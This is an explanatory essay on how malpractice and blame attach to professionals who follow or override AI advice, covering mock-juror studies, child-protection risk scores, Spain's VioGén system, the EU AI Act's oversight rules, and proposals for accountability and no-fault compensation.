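Legal scholars have warned that malpractice law could discourage physicians from following unusual AI advice, because the law favours standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this with a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults, surveyed in March 2020. Each participant read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a nonstandard dose five times as large. The physician either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version.

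Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, whereas American juries are made up of laypeople.

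| AI's recommendation | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Comparing physicians who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, a physician who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it hadn't, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was the same for the nonstandard dose. Giving the standard dose instead of the nonstandard one added only 0.68 points, so participants cared more about agreement with the AI than about standard practice.

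By 2023 the two effects among US adults had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29 points. Opinions of AI may have changed, but the samples may also have differed. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of their US participants, mostly for failing attention checks or not finishing, and Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of theirs.

German physicians were fairly forgiving of the nonstandard dose if the AI had recommended it, rating it 0.76 points higher than when the AI had advised against it. Among German adults, the difference was only 0.07 points and could easily be due to chance. The Johns Hopkins clinicians, by contrast, thought less of a colleague for using AI. The German physicians may have been more tolerant because the hospital in this story used the system routinely.

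Every scenario ended in harm, so a physician who accepted the AI system's advice had followed wrong advice. Tobia and colleagues treat the rejected advice as right, although a bad result from one dose doesn't prove that the other would have worked. On that reading, US adults blamed physicians less for following wrong advice than for rejecting right advice. But no participant read about a physician without an AI system, so the experiment can't show whether following the advice reduced blame or rejecting it increased it.

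### A missed brain bleed

Bernstein and colleagues added that missing comparison in a study published in NEJM AI in 2025. As Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains, more than 1,300 laypeople acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a patient's brain or an abnormality in the chest. These are the results for the brain bleed:

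| What mock jurors read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and they learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Agreeing with a wrong all-clear did little on its own to protect the radiologist from blame. The share who blamed her fell from 56% to 50%, a drop that could be due to chance. Contradicting a correct warning raised the share by almost 20 points. In this case, ignoring correct advice increased blame more than following wrong advice reduced it.

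When jurors knew how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong, however, agreeing with it did protect the radiologist considerably from blame. If the error rate was low, they may have concluded that a bleed the software missed must have been hard to see. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right, and says that once they know it makes mistakes, they have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

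The radiologist's procedure also affects whom jurors blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study with 282 mock jurors, published in Nature Health in March 2026. The AI correctly flagged the bleed, but the radiologist missed it. She read the scan either once, after seeing the flag, or twice, before and after seeing it. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient when she read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did when she read it twice.

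The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study, so reading the scan first without the AI seems to have removed most of the extra blame for contradicting it. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so jurors must have cared about how the radiologist reached her decision. They may have cared about the number of readings, their order, or both. The study cannot show whether two readings catch more bleeds, because the radiologist missed this one in both versions. According to AJMC (2026), it is also unknown whether a second reading reduces blame when the AI misses the abnormality too.

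### When self-protection favours following doubtful advice

Suppose a physician receives a standard recommendation, and the patient is harmed only if the physician gives the wrong dose. The 2020 ratings can roughly measure blame if we define blame as how far a rating falls below the maximum of 7.

| | She follows the advice | She ignores the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | No harm, no blame | Harm, blame of 3.13 |
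| The advice is wrong | Harm, blame of 1.23 | No harm, no blame |

If she thinks the advice is right with probability *q* and cares only about blame, she should follow it when

*q* × 3.13 > (1 − *q*) × 1.23

This is true whenever *q* is above 28%. If she puts *q* between 28% and 50%, she protects herself by following advice that she thinks is probably wrong, and her patients do worse on average. For a nonstandard recommendation, the threshold is 44%. With the American ratings from 2023, the two thresholds are 41% and 48%, so self-protection changes her decision over a much narrower range of *q*.

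This calculation treats both mistakes as equally harmful, which is unrealistic in radiology. Suppose the blame for an unnecessary test is 0.05 (an invented figure) and the blame for a missed bleed equals the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient. A radiologist without AI would then order a test whenever she thought the chance of a bleed was above 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.56), or 8.2%. Her threshold would fall to 6.3% if the AI flagged the scan and rise to 9.1% if it gave an all-clear.

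Most of her caution would therefore exist without any software, because the two mistakes bring very different amounts of blame. The flag makes her somewhat more cautious. If the software raises many false alarms, even this small change could send a lot of healthy people for tests. Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that the serious consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI discourage radiologists from disagreeing at all, and that patients bear the anxiety and expense of the extra tests.

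### Blame outside medicine

In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested the worry that officials would rely too much on an algorithm because they feared punishment for departing from it. In two survey experiments about judges, with three representative US samples, they found no support for the effects they had predicted. Following an algorithm may therefore protect judges from public blame less than Albright's explanation suggests. But a judge could still follow recommendations if she believes they protect her, or if she worries more about journalists and election opponents than about ordinary voters.

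In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) measured punishment with real money. Decision-makers could take 100 points for themselves, or take 60 and give 40 to a climate charity. Some first read advice encouraging one choice or the other, written by a person or by the AI model GPT-4. Then 633 evaluators could each spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for each point spent.

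Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice. They spent about a fifth less (4.34) when the choice followed advice to be selfish, and 13% more (6.12) when it went against advice to be generous. Whether the advice came from AI or a person made almost no difference to the punishment, although evaluators held selfish people more responsible if they had followed AI.

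Evaluators even spent slightly more on punishing generous people who had ignored advice to be selfish (about 2.2 points, compared with 1.9 when there was no advice). So ignoring advice may bring some blame regardless of the result. But these decision-makers knew which option was selfish, whereas a physician who follows wrong advice usually thinks the advice is right.

People may put less blame on someone who hands the whole decision to a machine. In Feier, Gogoll and Uhl's *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether to let their own performance determine another participant's pay or to delegate the task. Some could delegate to another participant, and others to an algorithm programmed to perform as well as the participants. The person whose pay was affected could then reward or punish the participant who made the choice.

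People treated those who had delegated to the algorithm more leniently than those who had delegated to a person, but only after a bad result. Participants apparently didn't anticipate this, because they were about as willing to delegate to a person as to the algorithm. The leniency may depend on the algorithm itself making the mistake, since Leib and colleagues found no such leniency when the algorithm only gave advice.

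Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, had people divide money jointly with either a person or a machine, and found no difference in how responsible or guilty they felt. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies of how observers assign blame, with 628 participants in total. In one of them, when observers blamed one party more, they blamed the other less, whether the parties were humans or machines.

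The law complicates blame because a machine can't be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They then learned that the AI couldn't legally bear any fault, and divided the fault again.

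One juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Dividing the AI's share proportionally among the others would have given the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The juror instead chose 25%, 30% and 45%, which lowered the company's original share. Nguyen and colleagues found that in 26 of 95 such judgements, the victim, the user or both received more than a proportional share and the company received less. The user received more in 16 of the 26. Some of these changes could be random, because no comparison group divided the fault twice without the legal information. Still, a user who hopes that jurors will blame the AI may be assigned some of its share.

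### What physicians and observers expect

Huang, George and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 physicians in India and 15 in Singapore about a proposed AI tool for choosing antibiotics (*Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*). Most thought they would be liable because they make the final decision. One resident physician in Singapore reasoned that clinicians remain responsible as long as they are free to override the tool. Others thought the hospital should take responsibility if it made the tool mandatory.

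A mandatory tool might therefore make physicians feel safer about following its advice, and some interviewees worried that it would encourage over-reliance. But a requirement to consult a tool doesn't oblige a physician to follow its advice, and a court could still ask why she had followed a bad recommendation. Junior doctors often answer first to a senior colleague. One in Singapore said that juniors would have to ignore the tool if the senior clinician, who bears more of the legal responsibility, didn't want to use it.

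Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI in psychiatry, saw risks both in following the AI and in disagreeing with it. One thought that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Others worried about their legal position if their own assessment didn't match the AI's. Someone who expects blame either way has no clear reason to rely more or less on the advice, but may well prefer not to have the tool at all.

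Observers may also misjudge how much the user could have done. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), one participant made decisions with the help of an automated system while another watched. Users tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limitations. Observers gave too little weight to the system's capabilities when they judged the user's responsibility. A manager who makes the same mistake might blame an employee for a bad result even though the employee was right to trust a system that was better than she was. Following advice would then protect the employee less than she expects.

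### From mock cases to real verdicts

Mock jurors read a short description alone, and nobody pays damages afterwards. Tobia and colleagues point out that real jurors would hear experts on both sides, who might disagree about whether the physician should have trusted the AI. Real jurors also must reach a verdict together, which could make the differences larger or smaller.

For example, suppose courts drew juries of twelve at random from people like those in the study of single and double readings. Before discussion, at least seven jurors would favour the patient in about 95% of juries if the radiologist had read the scan once, and in about 47% if she had read it twice. If juries usually settled on the view that most members started with, a 22-point gap in individual opinions would become a 48-point gap in verdicts, although a persuasive expert could just as easily remove the gap.

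These medical studies also start from a patient who has already been harmed. A physician deciding what to do has to consider how likely harm is. If she is confident that the advice is dangerous, ignoring it may be the safest choice for both her and the patient. None of the studies measured whether physicians follow more advice because they expect jurors to react this way.

Tacconelli and colleagues write that there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper, still treats as an open question whether a surgeon is negligent for following flawed advice or for ignoring better advice. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and others take years. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites figures from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit over CT came eight years after the scan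 was introduced and the first over MRI came after four.

Courts have punished lawyers for relying on AI. Leib and colleagues mention fines of $1,000 to $15,000, and a case in which a judge recommended a $15,000 fine for an attorney whose filings contained false information. Relying on AI didn't excuse these lawyers, but a lawyer can usually check a filing more easily than a physician can check a diagnosis.

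## Designing accountability to reduce automation bias

When an organisation gives its staff an algorithm, it also decides, often by default, who will question their decisions and what that person will see. Child-protection agencies have tried several arrangements. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a caseworker often has only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator, and software may rate the family's risk. If she dismisses a real danger, a child may be badly hurt, but a needless investigation puts a family through a frightening visit and leaves the agency less time for other children.

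### The audience and its questions

Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that the caseworker should answer to someone who knows the work and whose opinion of the case she doesn't know, so that she has a reason to read the file carefully and can't guess which answer will please. Her own manager may be a poor choice if he bought the software and often praises it. A senior caseworker from another team would probably be better, especially if he reaches his own view of the file before he sees the recommendation, because he then can't simply treat agreement with the software as correct. This advice rests mainly on experiments without algorithms, and it could backfire if she sees the outsider as a hostile inspector and concentrates on defending herself.

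Deciding what the reviewer should judge is harder. In the forecasting experiment by Chang and colleagues, people who were accountable only for outcomes were the most accurate, but they received scores about three times a month. A caseworker who doesn't send an investigator may never hear of the family again unless something terrible happens. If she were accountable only for outcomes, she would have a reason to investigate almost everyone, trading one kind of error for another as the tennis umpires did.

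Judging a caseworker on her process avoids this problem but can teach her to satisfy a checklist. One compromise is to judge individual caseworkers on what they looked at and how they weighed it, and to judge the agency's procedure on outcomes, since luck matters less over hundreds of cases. The forecasters who answered for both process and outcomes had results between those of the groups that answered for only one, but they worked without an algorithm, and each person answered for both instead of sharing that responsibility with an agency.

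The caseworker also needs to know about the review before she decides, while she can still look at the file again. Experiments with airline pilots and with students choosing job applicants suggest that announcing a review may do little on its own. If the agency also asks the caseworker for a first judgement before showing her the score, she may later defend that judgement against good advice. The reviewer could leave the first judgement out of the assessment, so that the caseworker doesn't look weak for changing her mind.

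### Prompts and records

A prompt can remind people of their responsibility when they need it. In Liu and Wu's experiment, physicians who saw reminders when they disagreed with the AI made more correct diagnoses, although it isn't clear why. Someone who accepts the advice without forming a view never sees such a prompt. If the prompt appears only when people try to override the AI, it also makes disagreeing slightly harder than agreeing. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, which at least ensures that they form their own view.

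A reviewer can check the caseworker's account of what she did against a record of what the software recommended and which documents she opened. Her account may be as unreliable as the pilots' memories of their flights. But if the reviewer also sees how often she agrees with the software, she may reject good advice to look independent, as Almog's freelancers did. The agency could therefore show the reviewer the record of each case he examines but not the caseworker's overall rate of agreement. The agency still needs some totals. Green, for example, recommends tracking overrides to find out whether staff treat racial groups differently.

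Some regulators give organisations a reason to want more overrides. Green describes guidance from European and British data protection authorities that decisions should count as fully automated if staff agree with an algorithm too often. An employer might respond by setting a quota for disagreement. Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and staff have to override 20. Even a caseworker who could spot every error would have to reject 10 correct recommendations to meet the quota, and would get 90 decisions right, the same number as if she had followed every recommendation.

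### When only overrides need reasons

Many organisations require people to explain why they departed from a recommendation but not why they accepted it, as Kentucky did with its bail judges. This rule should discourage careless overrides and leave a record of the rest, but it also makes agreeing easier than overriding.

Suppose a caseworker receives 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong. She skims each file and gets a fairly good idea of how likely the recommendation is to be wrong.

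| Number of cases | Chance that each recommendation is wrong | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 4 |
| 5 | 40% | 2 |
| 10 | 20% | 2 |
| 80 | 2.5% | 2 |

A full check takes six minutes and always reveals whether the recommendation is right. She overrides only after a check has revealed an error, and she considers it worth 20 minutes of her time to correct one. If *p* is the chance that a recommendation is wrong, she checks it when

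20*p* > 6

This means she checks whenever *p* is above 30%. She checks ten cases, finds six errors and gets 96 decisions right.

Now suppose that she has to spend ten minutes writing reasons for every override. Finding an error still lets her correct it, but it also brings her ten minutes of paperwork, so she checks only when

(20 − 10)*p* > 6

The threshold rises to 60%. She checks only the five most suspicious cases, finds four errors and gets 94 decisions right. If the form took 15 minutes, she would check nothing and follow all ten wrong recommendations. Although the paperwork is required only for overrides, it also discourages her from looking for errors.

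Under a different rule, a reviewer picks a tenth of her cases at random, whether she accepted or overrode the algorithm's recommendation, and spends ten minutes explaining each one. She is equally likely to have to explain a case whichever way she decides, so the paperwork no longer affects her choice, and she goes back to checking ten cases.

If the reviewer also judges her reasoning, she has a further reason to check. Suppose he gives her a bad mark for accepting a recommendation unchecked when the file contained warning signs, as it does in the 20 most suspicious cases. If she dislikes a bad mark as much as 30 minutes of extra work, skipping a check in one of these cases costs her 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes on average. She then checks when

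20*p* + 3 > 6

so her threshold falls to 15%.

| Rule | Cases checked | Errors found | Correct decisions | Minutes spent on reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 10 | 6 | 96 | 0 |
| Reasons for every override | 5 | 4 | 94 | 40 |
| Reasons for a random tenth, not judged | 10 | 6 | 96 | 100 |
| Reasons for a random tenth, judged | 20 | 8 | 98 | 100 |

Using the judged sample catches four more errors than requiring reasons for every override. It takes 90 more minutes of checking and 60 more of explaining, or about 38 minutes per extra error, plus the reviewer's time. That seems worthwhile if the error would leave a child in danger.

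But the reviewer has to be able to recognise good reasoning. In the forecasting experiment, people held accountable for their process wrote more persuasive explanations but were no more accurate. A caseworker could also copy a fluent argument from the software. Comparing her explanation with the record of what she opened would make copying harder.

A random tenth of her decisions also contains few overrides. If she overrides eight recommendations, the reviewer will see fewer than one of them on average. He may want to examine more, but if he examined half of the overrides and only one in twenty acceptances, an override would again take an average of 4.5 minutes more of her time than an acceptance.

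The caseworker in the example never overrides correct advice, but many real people do. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm, and paperwork that discouraged their poor overrides might have improved their decisions. An agency therefore needs to know how good its staff's overrides are before it decides whether to discourage them. It can find out by reviewing both the recommendations staff accept and the ones they override. If it only collects reasons for overrides, it won't learn about the errors that staff accepted. Green lists written justifications and supervisor approval among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate.

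### Allegheny County's approval rule

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, requires approval for only some overrides. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the county's child-welfare hotline has used a risk score from 1 to 20 since August 2016. If a child's risk of removal from home scores 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", meaning the agency should investigate. Staff can still decide against investigating if a supervisor approves.

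Because of a technical fault, some of the software's inputs were wrong, and staff occasionally saw a score that was too high or too low. To study how staff handled these errors, De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the software should have shown and compared staff decisions across 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, including the period before staff had the software.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases with the "mandatory" label, so they overrode about a third of these labels even though they needed approval to do so. When the label appeared only because of the fault, they still investigated 57% of cases, though the lower rate suggests that they noticed some of the errors. Some of those investigations may have been justified anyway, since a corrected score below 18 doesn't mean that a child is safe.

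Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases that showed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Of the cases they investigated, more than half of the underrated ones led the agency to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that staff had noticed real problems and weren't just being cautious.

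The highest range of scores was the only one in which staff clearly corrected scores that were too high, and it was also where they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a case. They needed no approval to correct low scores, but this difference may not explain why they corrected those more readily than high ones. Having to ask a supervisor may have led them to look again, or the errors in the highest range may have been easier to see.

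The study can't separate the effect of the approval rule from that of the score. After the tool arrived, staff investigated 71% of cases that deserved the "mandatory" label, up from 58%, while the overall share they investigated stayed around 45%. Both the score and the rule could have contributed to this increase. Comparing cases that scored 17 with cases that scored 18, before and after the tool arrived, would help isolate the combined effect of the label and the approval rule.

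De-Arteaga and colleagues think that seeing the original records and having learned to make decisions without a score helped staff notice the tool's mistakes. Newer staff who have always had the tool may be less able to do so. Without the original records, caseworkers would have had little to check the score against, however accountable they were.

### Team decisions in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five staff, led by at least one supervisor, made the decisions. Each team heard the full report about the child, could then look up a score from 1 to 20, and discussed the case until everyone agreed. Managers encouraged the teams to look at the score, but staff faced no professional consequences if they didn't. Even so, the teams' notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where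 it was available.

The trial covered 4,681 children and ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Researchers randomly chose the households for which teams could see a score. Children in those households later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. The teams investigated about the same share of families with and without the score, so the benefit seems to have come from better choices about which families to investigate.

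The teams achieved this without investigating more of the children with high scores, so they weren't simply following the scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have alone. Forcing them to investigate every family above a certain score would probably have made decisions worse. The teams had a good reason to disagree with the algorithm because they knew what the current report alleged, while the algorithm relied mainly on the family's history. Training before the trial had included such cases, for example a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires to be investigated even if the child has no history with the agency and therefore a low score.

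In line with the research on accountability, each team member had to persuade colleagues who had heard the same report, and the team took notes on every case, whether or not it agreed with the score. But the teams without a score worked in the same way, so the trial measures the effect of the algorithm on group decisions, not the effect of the group or its notes. To measure that effect, an agency would have to randomly assign cases to either teams or individual caseworkers and give both the score.

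### Police risk ratings in Spain

In Spain, police use VioGén, an Interior Ministry system, to decide how much protection to offer women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level, which the officer can raise. In a 2022 audit, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the software's level in about 95% of cases.

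Such a high rate of agreement doesn't prove automation bias, because the software bases its rating on the officer's own answers and the two will often agree anyway. But the officer has some reason to accept a rating that is too low. Raising it commits the police to more work based on her judgement, while leaving it unchanged lets her cite the software's rating in her defence if the woman is attacked. To find out whether officers accept too many low ratings, the police could have specialists reassess a random sample of cases without seeing the software's rating.

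### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems such as hiring software, explicitly mentions automation bias. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to stay aware that they may follow the output automatically or trust it too much. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it.

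This is a duty to make awareness possible. It doesn't require overseers to justify their decisions to anyone, or providers to show that people catch errors. *Article 26*, published by the European Commission, separately requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties don't apply yet. In 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an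 independent guide to the changes. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14.

If a system is on the market before its deadline, new units of the same model can remain exempt as long as the design doesn't change significantly. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain systems that public authorities use. The amended Act also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for some AI in products if other EU safety laws protect people at least as well.

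In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce and that focusing on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause automation bias. There is also only modest evidence that awareness reduces automation bias. In the NASA experiment, training about automation errors made students follow fewer wrong instructions but didn't help them notice unannounced events.

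Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum work. In the flight task, a second crew member made no significant difference, but the two students watched the same screen together. Separate checks should work better, as long as the second person doesn't know the first person's conclusion.

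### Blame for errors that users can't prevent

Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person who nominally controls an automated system can take the blame when it fails. Elish compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. After the reactor shut down, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators relied on another reading, which misled them into thinking there was too much water. They turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that workers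 were trying to unclog when the accident began.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but a harsher penalty wouldn't have helped them find out how much water was in the reactor. Similarly, if the caseworker's file contains evidence against only six of ten wrong recommendations, blaming her for missing the other four can't help her find them. The blame can lead her to investigate more families to protect herself, or to avoid the software.

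Green extends this criticism to laws that require human oversight. About half of the 41 laws and policy documents Green reviewed restrict decisions made "solely" by algorithms. An agency can avoid these restrictions by having someone approve the decisions without much thought. Other policies emphasise staff discretion or require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people can't reliably provide any of these forms of oversight because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Organisations often rely on staff to catch an algorithm's errors even when they adopted it because it predicts better than those staff.

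According to Green, oversight rules also let leaders take credit for an algorithm's successes and blame staff for its failures. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such a system.

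The child-protection studies are the best evidence against Green's claim that oversight doesn't work. In Colorado, people using the algorithm probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, and in Allegheny County, staff corrected many scores that were too low. Green cites the Allegheny study but gives more weight to the many experiments in which people overrode algorithms badly. The Allegheny results also partly support Green, since staff still investigated most of the families wrongly labeled "mandatory". People seem able to oversee an algorithm usefully if they have information it lacks, but even then they miss many errors.

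Green also objects that human oversight can make an unjust system look acceptable, and better oversight wouldn't solve that problem. Even a caseworker who corrects every false match can't decide whether the police should use facial recognition at all. Green therefore wants agencies to justify each algorithm in a public report before they adopt it, and to test whether staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the proposal, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the tool. This would make leaders answer for choices that only they can make. But leaders could use the approval to avoid blame, so the approving body would need to review the monitoring results and be willing to withdraw its consent.

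### Sharing responsibility with the organisation

Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, make a similar argument about the workplace. Staff usually remain responsible for the final decision but have no say in whether to use the software. Their employer may also expect them to work faster while checking recommendations they only partly understand. Adensamer and colleagues worry about conflicts of interest between managers and staff, and about "responsibility vacuums" in which nobody is responsible for certain duties. With the Vienna Chamber of Labour, they developed guidelines and a digital tool, Vera, which helps organisations map who is responsible for what and find such gaps before introducing the software.

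People may check less if they share responsibility. In the flight task, students who felt they could leave responsibility to the aid made more errors, and physicians in Liu and Wu's study may have done worse when told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. Neither result is conclusive, but both are reasons to avoid splitting responsibility for the same task by percentages.

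It seems better to divide accountability by task. The caseworker could answer for reading the file and noticing evidence against the recommendation. Her managers could answer for choosing the software, training her and giving her enough time to check. The developer could answer for errors that nobody at the agency could have seen. If the caseworker skipped a six-minute check because she had 60 cases and only three minutes for each, a reviewer should question her managers.

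### No-fault compensation

Medicine also raises the question of who should pay an injured patient. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, argue that AI strengthens the case for compensating patients without requiring proof of fault. In England, a patient injured after a physician followed AI advice might have to consider suing both the hospital and the developer, and it may be hard to find out why the software made its mistake.

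They imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who examines a patient with chest pain. Following the department's guideline, she consults an AI system. She believes it is more accurate than the average heart specialist, and overruling it may feel to her like overruling a senior colleague. It gives a 76% chance of one condition, 13% of a second and 11% of several others combined. She treats the first condition, but the patient has one of the rarer ones, for which the treatment is dangerous. The law could find her negligent if an emergency specialist would have made the right decision, even though her department told her to use the system.

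If the system's percentages are accurate, about 24 of every 100 such patients don't have the most likely condition. A reviewer who judged the clinician only on outcomes would therefore blame her for some errors that were predictable from those percentages. It would be more useful to review her process, such as by asking whether she had considered what the treatment would do if the diagnosis was wrong.

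New Zealand has had a compensation scheme for personal injuries, including medical ones, since 1974. Patients can't sue for damages. From 1992 they had to show a medical error to get compensation, but since 2005 they have only had to show that the injury wasn't a necessary or ordinary result of the treatment. Holm and colleagues report that the 2005 change gave more patients access to compensation but increased the cost. Supporters of such schemes also expect physicians to report errors more openly when they don't fear a lawsuit, which would help a hospital discover which of its software's recommendations are wrong.

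Critics object that without lawsuits physicians have less reason to be careful. This could happen under the penalty model of checking. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile only if the penalty for an uncaught error was above about 8.3. Suppose a physician's penalty is 10 and fear of a lawsuit accounts for 4 of it. Abolishing lawsuits would lower the penalty to 6, so she would stop checking.

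A hospital could prevent this by reviewing a random sample of her decisions, because it can still ask physicians how they decided even when patients are compensated without proof of fault. No-fault compensation could also make physicians more willing to override wrong advice, since they would no longer fear jurors who punish disagreement with AI. Researchers could begin to test which effect is larger by giving physicians in England and New Zealand the same cases and the same AI advice, some of it wrong, although the two groups also differ in other ways.
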